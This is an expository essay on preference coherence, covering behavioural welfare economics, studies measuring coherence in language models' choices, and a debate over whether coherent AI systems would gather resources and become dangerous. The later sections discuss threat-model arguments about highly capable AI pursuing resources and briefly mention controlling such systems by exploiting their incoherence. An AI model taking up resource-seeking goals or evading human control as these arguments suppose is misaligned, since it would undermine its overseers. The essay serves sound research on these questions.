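The result is somewhat uncertain. Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the tags had appeared on other products or at other times, and 7% of these placebo tests showed a fall at least as large on one measure of sales. The sight of 750 new tags may also have put some people off. But data on beer consumption from 1970 to 2003 support the result. A tax that raised the shelf price by 1% reduced consumption by 0.87%, while an equal tax added at the register reduced it by 0.20%.

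The effect seems to arise because shoppers know about the tax but don't think about it while shopping. In a survey, the typical shopper knew whether 7 out of 8 products were taxable. To measure how much a tax harms shoppers, Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose well when the full price is visible and that a tax affects their welfare only through what they end up buying. The first assumption is plausible because the two frames differ in how easily shoppers can see what they will pay, and nearly everyone wants to pay less for the same deodorant.

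### Modelling the distortion

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant instead favour assuming that a stable preference exists and modelling how frames distort it. They give the example of someone who considers only the first few options. Suppose a menu lists pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy, in that order, and a diner likes anchovy best and pepperoni least. The diner orders pepperoni after reading only the first item, mushroom after reading two, and anchovy after reading all three.

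P* ranks none of these toppings, because for any two of them, the diner sometimes chooses each when the other is available. With this kind of diner, P* ranks x above y only if the diner both likes x more and reads it first, so it treats reading order and taste alike. The model separates them because, when two toppings are available, the diner's choice after reading one item shows the reading order, and the choice after reading both shows the preference.

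The conclusion depends on whether the model is correct. If reading a long menu leads the diner to try something unusual and later regret it, the quick choices may be the better guide to the diner's welfare. Goldin and Reck object that rival models often fit the same choices but lead to different recommendations.

### People who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck use weaker assumptions to study the pension plan, where they observe each employee under only one default:

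- An employee's preference about joining doesn't depend on the default.
- The default an employee faces is unrelated to what they would choose under either policy. The company switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998, and the employees it hired before and after were similar.
- Employees who would make the same choice under both policies prefer what they choose.
- Nobody would join if they had to sign up but leave if the company enrolled them.

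The 49.1% who signed up would therefore also have stayed in under automatic enrolment, and the 14.1% who opted out wouldn't have signed up. Together, these consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them (49.1/63.2) prefer to join.

The other 36.8% go along with the default, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what we assume about them:

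| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have too little at stake to override it | 56.1% | 69.2% |

Without the fourth assumption, up to 14.1% of employees could be contrarians who join only when they have to sign up. We could then be sure only that at least 35.0% want the plan, even though 49.1% or more joined under each policy.

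The third assumption fails if a bias affects people under both defaults. An employee might stay out of the plan under either default because they are impatient, and regret it at sixty. Whether someone counts as consistent also depends on which frames the analyst considers. If the analyst varied the length of the form too, some employees who ignore the default might choose differently, and fewer would count as consistent.

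### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people who respond to frames have an underlying preference to recover. They argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists, they say, explain the faults but take the inner agent's consistent preferences for granted.

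They accept that some choices are mistakes, as when someone picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity. But in one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, and neither lacked information. The gap may be unreasonable, but we can't tell from it which value is wrong. Describing the outcomes in terms of objects and money doesn't help either, since it shows only that the answers conflict.

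Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the more prominent one. Removing Joe's limitations therefore needn't reveal a hidden preference. SuperReasoner is like the person torn between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

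Drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach, they add that Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". His preferences conflict only if we decide that cake at the front is the same thing as cake at the back. Whether he violates a principle of rationality depends on how theorists "cut up the world", and they can't work out how to do that from decision theory alone. Rubinstein and Salant likewise note that one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object.

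The objection is strongest against methods that assign everyone a complete preference, as Goldin and Reck's estimates for the whole workforce do. It is weaker against P*, which would leave Joe's cake and fruit unranked. Infante and colleagues reply that P* is unhelpful on its own, and that excluding suspect situations is another way of purifying preferences. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the criticism if we rethink why welfare economics should respect choices. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) also answers Sugden's criticisms, but Sugden (2021) maintains that most work in the field implicitly relies on an inner rational agent.

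The two sides partly disagree about what welfare should depend on. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, some approaches infer what is good for people by requiring it to be independent of context, while others do so by treating the consumer as sovereign. We have to choose between them in Joe's case, because his choices depend on context.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. The structural account seems to answer the psychological objection, because an economist can use consistency as a standard for Joe's preferences without claiming that a consistent agent exists inside him. But Joe would meet that standard equally well by always preferring cake or always preferring fruit, so the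 cafeteria manager still doesn't know which to put at the front.

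## Measuring the coherence of language models

Language models are easier to test for coherence than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing the wording or the order of the options. The researcher still has to decide what the model is choosing between, and in many studies it is choosing between sentences.

### A ranking of 500 sentences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 short texts, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two texts at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They tested 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones, usually asking about each pair ten times in each order.

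To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of outcome x varies randomly from one answer to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the answers.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had firmer preferences with fewer cycles, and a single utility function fitted those preferences better. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

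This is good evidence that the larger models have something like a ranking of these sentences. But the test counts every sentence as a separate outcome, so it can't detect when a model ranks the same situation differently under two descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues checked the effect of wording on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put long software logs in front. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But none of these changes redescribes an outcome the way "200 saved" and "400 dead" do.

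### Always picking "A"

GPT-4o picked whichever option was listed first when asked to choose between a car and $3,000. It picked $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and that models express indifference by always picking the same letter when the question doesn't allow a tie. They therefore count such answers as an even split, which makes the fitted utilities predict choices better.

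GPT-4o might instead have a preferential gap, like the person torn between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and keep picking "A" over a wide range of amounts. Three amounts are too few to tell whether it would.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts the same behaviour as incoherence. If we average over both orders, a model that always picks the first option is indifferent between all outcomes, and a utility function that rates them equally fits it perfectly. If we instead show it each pair once in a random order, its choices look like coin tosses, and about a quarter of all triples form cycles.

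Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from the website Quora, more capable models made choices that formed fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the six models that most favoured options in one position weakened this to −0.60. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the correlation without such models was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance among 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because they consider a model that cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That seems right for testing whether someone could steer a model by reordering its options, but less so for learning what it prefers.

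### Neutral answers and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries but added a neutral option, and GPT-4o then consistently valued lives equally. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again ranked some countries above others. The neutral answers may only reflect training to sound fair, but the forced choices may exaggerate a slight leaning.

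The calculation can exaggerate it further. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of saving N people from a country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If a is the same for two countries, the model values one life from country 2 as much as e^((b₂ − b₁)/a) lives from country 1. This exchange rate depends on the gap b₂ − b₁ relative to a, which measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of people saved. A model whose preferences hardly depend on that number will therefore show extreme exchange rates even if the gap is small. If a were twice as large and the gap stayed the same, a rate of 10 to 1 would become about 3 to 1.

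*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a study by Rozen and colleagues that also found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. Some newer designs include checks for this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adopts the axiom that two labels for the same option must have the same probability, which makes part of description invariance an explicit requirement. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which asks models to choose between films, compares the number of cycles in their choices with the numbers that coin tosses and a consistent but noisy chooser would produce.

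### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used the same kind of sentences but rewrote each outcome they took from *Utility Engineering* in seven versions, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets after checking them with another model, then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version A⁺ to A, it should also prefer A⁺ to B.

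A model passes on a given ladder and statement if its chance of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models directly compared two versions of a ladder's outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could evidently tell which was better.

The pass rate didn't rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but it rose whenever the model could reason before answering:

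| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

We can't compare the 59.5% pass rate directly with a cycle rate below 1%, because a model must get six steps in a row right to pass. If the steps were independent, a model that got about 92% of them right would pass about 60% of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.6). A drop from 100% to 95% also counts as a failure, although it creates no cycle.

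The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always rejects the ladder's outcome passes every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from insensitivity to the differences between versions.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

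Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

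The models could do better work, since the work they did when told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The promised consequence could also affect quality, because work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached. But most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so even the low-ranked ones were good, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The result shows that models can rank descriptions of outcomes consistently without working harder for the outcomes they rank higher, but it doesn't show that they have no goals.

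### Incoherence as variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something else, namely how much a model's mistakes vary when it attempts the same task repeatedly. They divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

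The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included questions on general knowledge, graduate-level science and AI safety, and 500 real software problems, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same task, which were about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy.

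This seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves coherence, but they compared the same model with reasoning on and off. The closest equivalent here is giving a model a larger reasoning budget, which slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is unreliable. In the software problems, each test either passes or fails. Suppose a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts. Its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is

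p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p.

A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time therefore goes from 10% to 90% incoherent.

The measure can also conflict with transitivity. The machine that picks toppings by their position in a circle makes the same choice every time, so any error it makes is all bias. It scores 0 even though no ranking fits its choices. A diner who likes two toppings equally and tosses a coin has transitive preferences, but if we count one topping as the right answer, half of the diner's error is variance.

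Someone has to supply the right answer to each task, and that answer may be unrelated to the goal the model pursues. A model that steadily pursued a goal these tasks didn't affect could answer them erratically and look incoherent. Hägele and colleagues also say they don't think their tasks involved badly specified training goals, and that bias could come to dominate where such goals exist. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained on the wrong goal would pursue it consistently.

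### The coherent thermostat

The paper also reports an earlier survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models, five ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Critics objected that a thermostat counts as highly coherent under this notion. A thermostat's behaviour is easy to summarize, but it looks like the pursuit of a goal only in the narrow conditions the thermostat was built for. If a window is open, it will heat the room all day, which we would call self-defeating in a person, who could have closed the window. The people in the survey may have been ranking simplicity, since an ant has fewer ways to undermine itself than a government does.

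Error-incoherence has a similar problem. A thermostat stuck on heating misses its target in the same way every time, so it scores 0.

### Which results depend on the outcomes?

| Study | What counts as an outcome | What counts as incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A sentence about the world | Choices that no ranking of the sentences fits |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A better or worse version of a sentence | Choosing an outcome less often after it improves |
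| Wang and colleagues | A task that the model then starts | Cycles among tasks |
| Hägele and colleagues | A right or wrong answer, or the software tests passed | Mistakes that vary between attempts |

More capable models produce fewer preference cycles both when the outcomes are sentences about the world and when they are questions that the models then answer. The evidence is weaker for professional tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which Wang and colleagues mention, found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. GPT-4o treated countries equally when given a neutral option, which suggests that its exchange rates depend even on the response format. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with more varied answers in exams, software tests and most sets of open-ended safety questions, but they didn't test whether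 it also makes preferences less transitive.

If a language model's choices fit a ranking of sentences, they would still be coherent if we added the wording or order of the options to each outcome, because coherent choices remain coherent when outcomes are described in finer detail. They might not be coherent if we described outcomes more coarsely, such as by how much money the model's user has left.

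Follow-ups from later in 2026 have mostly kept the older kinds of outcome. In October, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared 12,500 pairs from a bank of 500 concepts, about a tenth of all possible pairs. Its score runs from 0 for a model with no preferences to 1 for a model with stable preferences, so it measures decisiveness as well as coherence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) comes closer to using a resource, because it gives models a person's description of their own tastes and tests whether the models' judgments fit a single utility function measured in dollars.

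The newest models that Ajayi, Wang and their colleagues tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Companies have since released more capable models, which these scores don't cover.

None of the four studies in the table tests whether a model will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with. An experimenter could test this by giving a shopping assistant a real budget, offering it Grace's series of gym memberships, and recording only the final membership and the money left.

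## Whether the choice of variables assumes the conclusion

If the shopping assistant failed that test, it would have wasted its user's money, and we could see the problem without a theorem. But people also use coherence to predict how machines that nobody has built will behave. They argue that a very capable system will be coherent, that a coherent system will gather money, energy and other resources, and that such a system will therefore be dangerous.

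Critics say that this argument is circular, for three reasons:

1. Calling a system coherent rules out some behaviour only after we choose the variables that describe outcomes.
2. Over variables such as money and energy, coherent systems tend to gather resources and avoid wasting them.
3. No theorem shows that a very capable system will be coherent over those variables and not some others.

If these premises are true, anyone who makes the prediction has assumed that the system will care about the variables we care about, which is most of what they set out to show. The first premise follows from Shah's construction, and Ngo reached a similar conclusion. The second needs extra assumptions about what agents want, but it seems roughly right. The third also seems right, because the analyst has to choose the outcomes to which the utility theorems apply.

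The charge came up in the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, where keith_wynroe objected that the theorem assumes utilities (their side of the exchange is in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*). They accepted that a utility maximizer might well be dangerous if it cared about the resources we think in terms of, but asked why a superintelligence should be one of the maximizers that do. They thought people switch between the safe claim that we can represent a system as maximizing utility and the much stronger claim that it will maximize something we recognize.

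Wentworth argued that training will penalize waste and that long-term planning requires a system to behave as if it maximizes utility over distant things. He added that he uses utility maximization mainly because it makes certain problems easy to illustrate, and that most of those problems remain without it.

Steven Byrnes suggested starting instead from the claim that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, then debating whether people will build them. This avoids the circularity by making the choice of variables an explicit premise. But keith_wynroe replied that a system can have preferences about the future without maximizing any resource in it, and can also have preferences about how it gets there.

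### Goals as codes

The two sides also disagreed about whether some descriptions of the world are better than others. Their dispute draws on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021), which treats pursuing a goal as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. Suppose a code has short names for states that contain a finished house and long names for states that contain piles of lumber. Builders who turn the lumber into a house then shorten the description of the world.

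Efficient codes give shorter names to likelier things. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for E and four for Q. The ideal length for something with probability P is log₂(1/P) bits. To turn a utility function u into a code, we first turn it into probabilities:

P(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes.

The length of the name for outcome x is then

L(x) = log₂(1/P(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x).

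Wentworth's version uses powers of e and lets us multiply u by any positive number first, which doesn't change the agent's choices. Suppose a diner has these utilities, so that Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Name | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Mushroom | 1 | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| No pizza | 0 | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

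Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, and the same holds on average for gambles. A coin toss between anchovy and no pizza has an expected utility of 1 and an average description length of 2 bits, the same as mushroom for certain. A diner who maximizes expected utility therefore also minimizes the average description length.

The probabilities in the table don't represent what the diner expects to happen. They describe the kind of world the diner is aiming for. Wentworth splits the average length into two parts:

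average length = uncertainty about the outcome + distance from the target probabilities.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits we waste by using a code designed for the wrong probabilities. For the coin toss, the uncertainty and the distance are each 1 bit. For mushroom, the uncertainty is 0 and the distance is 2 bits.

The number of bits saved doesn't measure how much an agent cares. The commenter localdeity imagined someone who likes three quarters of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and hates the rest. Picking out one state takes 100 bits if it can be any of them, and 99.58 bits if it must be one the person likes. Satisfying this person therefore narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however strongly they feel. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because a small number means that the person is easy to please and that others probably give up little to please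 them.

### The dispute over coding schemes

The equivalence works for any utility function, so it doesn't determine which variables to use. As keith_wynroe pointed out, we can take any system, look at its effects on some distant region, and choose a code that gives those effects the shortest names. Suppose we give the name "0" to "pepperoni and $3 less" and longer names to everything else. The diner who pays to trade toppings in a circle then shortens the description of the world as much as possible. On this view, every system optimizes something relative to some code, and fixing the code in advance amounts to restricting the goals we consider.

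Another commenter, dxu, replied in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies* that the shortest descriptions of something in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between the languages. Physical machines can't use languages that need an astronomically long translator, so dxu concluded that nearly all the languages these machines can use will agree on which goals are natural.

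The first step is a theorem, but keith_wynroe objected that it allows very different priors (judgements of how likely each goal is before we see any evidence). Suppose the translators are 100 bits long, or about 12 typed characters. In one language, the goal of earning money might take 50 bits to state and a bizarre goal 150, and in the other language the lengths could be swapped. If we halve a goal's prior probability for each extra bit, earning money is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable as the bizarre goal in the first language, and the reverse is true in the second.

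dxu answered that a language can give a complicated goal a short name only if the language itself is complicated. This is right, because we could otherwise shorten the goal in the first language by adding a translator. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language built to show how this works. It is identical to an existing language, except that one very short program stands for a chosen long one. Any translator for it has to contain the long program or some equally good description of it.

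The next step is much weaker. dxu claimed that a policy of following moral rules, restated as a goal about the history of the universe, would probably take about 2^(10^80) bits to describe. That might be true of a table that scores every possible history, but a program doesn't need a table. For example, a program for Shah's utility function need be only slightly longer than one for the policy it rewards, and a rule like "Never use your little finger" is short in any ordinary language. Physical limits therefore don't rule out goals about histories, and keith_wynroe was right to doubt dxu's number.

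Sensible languages may still agree fairly well. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of that size is small compared with the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but large compared with a goal that we can state in a sentence. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

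Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the dependence on a machine by using the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He imagined computers emulating one another at random and asked whether the process would settle into stable probabilities, which could then measure how natural each computer is. He proved that it doesn't settle when we include all computers. Restricting the set can help somewhat, but then someone has to choose the set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly points out that requiring a short translator to a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

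The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction whose prior gives more weight to shorter programs, changing the machine that runs the programs changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant, because evidence eventually corrects a bad starting point. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with the same kind of prior, can misbehave drastically with a badly chosen machine. It also shows that a well-known measure of intelligence based on such a prior is entirely subjective.

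Evidence about an agent's goals can correct our prior only if the possible goals predict different choices. The two interpretations of Ann, who will never learn what happened to her friend, predict identical behaviour, so our language will determine which one we favour however long we watch her.

### Grue

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, and suggests that it is easier to argue for an intuitively natural encoding than for an intuitively natural machine. An example published by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1955 shows why we can't replace intuition with simplicity by choosing the simplest language.

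An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody does. It is bleen if it is blue and someone observes it before t, or if it is green and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first seen after t.

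Whether "grue" seems more complicated than "green" depends on the language we start with. We need a date to define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. To compare the languages fairly, we would need a third language, and we would have to choose that one too.

Toppings can be redefined in the same way. Let "mushperoni" mean mushroom until midnight tonight and pepperoni afterwards, and let "pepproom" mean the reverse. A diner who has always chosen mushroom over pepperoni has also always chosen mushperoni over pepproom. If the diner picks mushroom again tomorrow, their preference is unchanged in our terms but reversed in the new ones.

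The two languages differ physically. Someone who has lost track of the date can see that an emerald is green but can't tell whether it is grue, and a machine that detects grue needs a clock as well as a colour sensor. Natural latents rely on the same kind of evidence, because they depend on how parts of the world are related, not on how long our words for them are. This gives us a reason to use green and mushroom when we predict the world, but it doesn't rule out an agent with a clock wanting mushperoni.

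### Training for efficiency

One way to avoid circularity is to explain why a system would become coherent over particular variables. Wentworth's point about training does this for resources that developers care about and can easily measure. As Arbital points out, it is enough that particular cases of incoherence cause clear losses and that training or redesign removes them, even if nobody notices that the system's preferences form a cycle.

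This answers keith_wynroe's question for the variables that developers measure. It also suggests that waste could survive in the variables they don't measure. According to Arbital, some kinds of training might produce a very capable agent without removing a particular form of incoherence. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to save fuel and time, but never records damage to customers' gates. We should expect the robot to trade off fuel and time fairly consistently, but we don't have the same reason to expect consistent choices about gates.

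A system trained for efficiency also won't necessarily try to gather resources. keith_wynroe agreed that training will shape a system's preferences, but saw "a huge step" from there to a system that maximizes resources. A booking program that always buys a $300 ticket instead of the same ticket for $350 wastes nothing, but we can't infer from that whether it would try to get an extra million dollars.

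### Coherence relative to someone who might exploit the agent

In another comment, dxu suggests judging a system's coherence from the observer's standpoint. If the observer can't find any series of interactions that would extract energy or other resources from the system for their own benefit, they can't exploit it. We then choose the variables based on what the observer could gain, so we don't have to guess what the system wants.

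*Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* applies a similar idea to beliefs. It considers a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the agent, so the agent can be coherent in this relative sense without knowing theorems that neither has proved. By contrast, *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency* describes the view that an agent's coherence depends only on its own degrees of belief.

On the relative view, a system can be coherent relative to one observer but not another. Suppose a trading system offers a share for slightly less than other traders will pay, but corrects its price within a thousandth of a second. A fast program could profit from this, but a person couldn't. This is a good reason not to plan on controlling a much more capable system by tricking it into bad trades.

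dxu also infers that a system you can't exploit must be at least as coherent as you are, which doesn't follow. Nobody can trick a block of granite out of its money. The person torn between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can avoid exploitation too, even though no utility function that values money fits their choices. And a system that loses resources may be doing what it wants. A charity gains money every month from a loyal donor, just as a trader gains money from the diner who swaps toppings in a circle. To tell the donor from the diner, we need to know what each of them wants.

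### Fixing the variables in advance

We can also treat the choice of variables as a hypothesis. If an analyst fixes the variables before predicting new behaviour, the prediction can fail, so the analyst hasn't assumed the conclusion.

Suppose we describe a diner's outcomes only by topping, and nine of the diner's choices put ten toppings in order, each preferred to the next. If the diner is coherent over toppings, we can predict the choice from each of the other 36 pairs. Someone who tossed a coin for each of those pairs would match all our predictions only once in about 69 billion (2³⁶) tries. If we had included the menu in each outcome, the first nine choices would not have helped us predict the other 36.

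Such tests can distinguish between languages when simplicity can't. If an analyst predicts that the diner will keep choosing mushperoni, and the diner chooses mushroom again tomorrow, the prediction is wrong. But someone could then invent a version of mushperoni that changes at a later date, so testing can rule out any one strange variable but never all of them at once.

The choice of language also matters less when the record is long, because a ranking can then shorten its description by far more than the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ. But analysts must report every set of variables they try. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

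Passing a coherence test shows that a system's choices fit a ranking over the chosen variables under the conditions of the test. To extend the result to a machine that nobody has built, we need a reason to think it will resemble the tested system in the relevant ways, such as evidence that its training will penalize the same kinds of waste. Even for an existing machine, the test may leave out the choices that matter. A machine that wants pizzas with an odd number of mushroom slices could pass a test based on toppings and money for years if it never had to pay to make the number odd.
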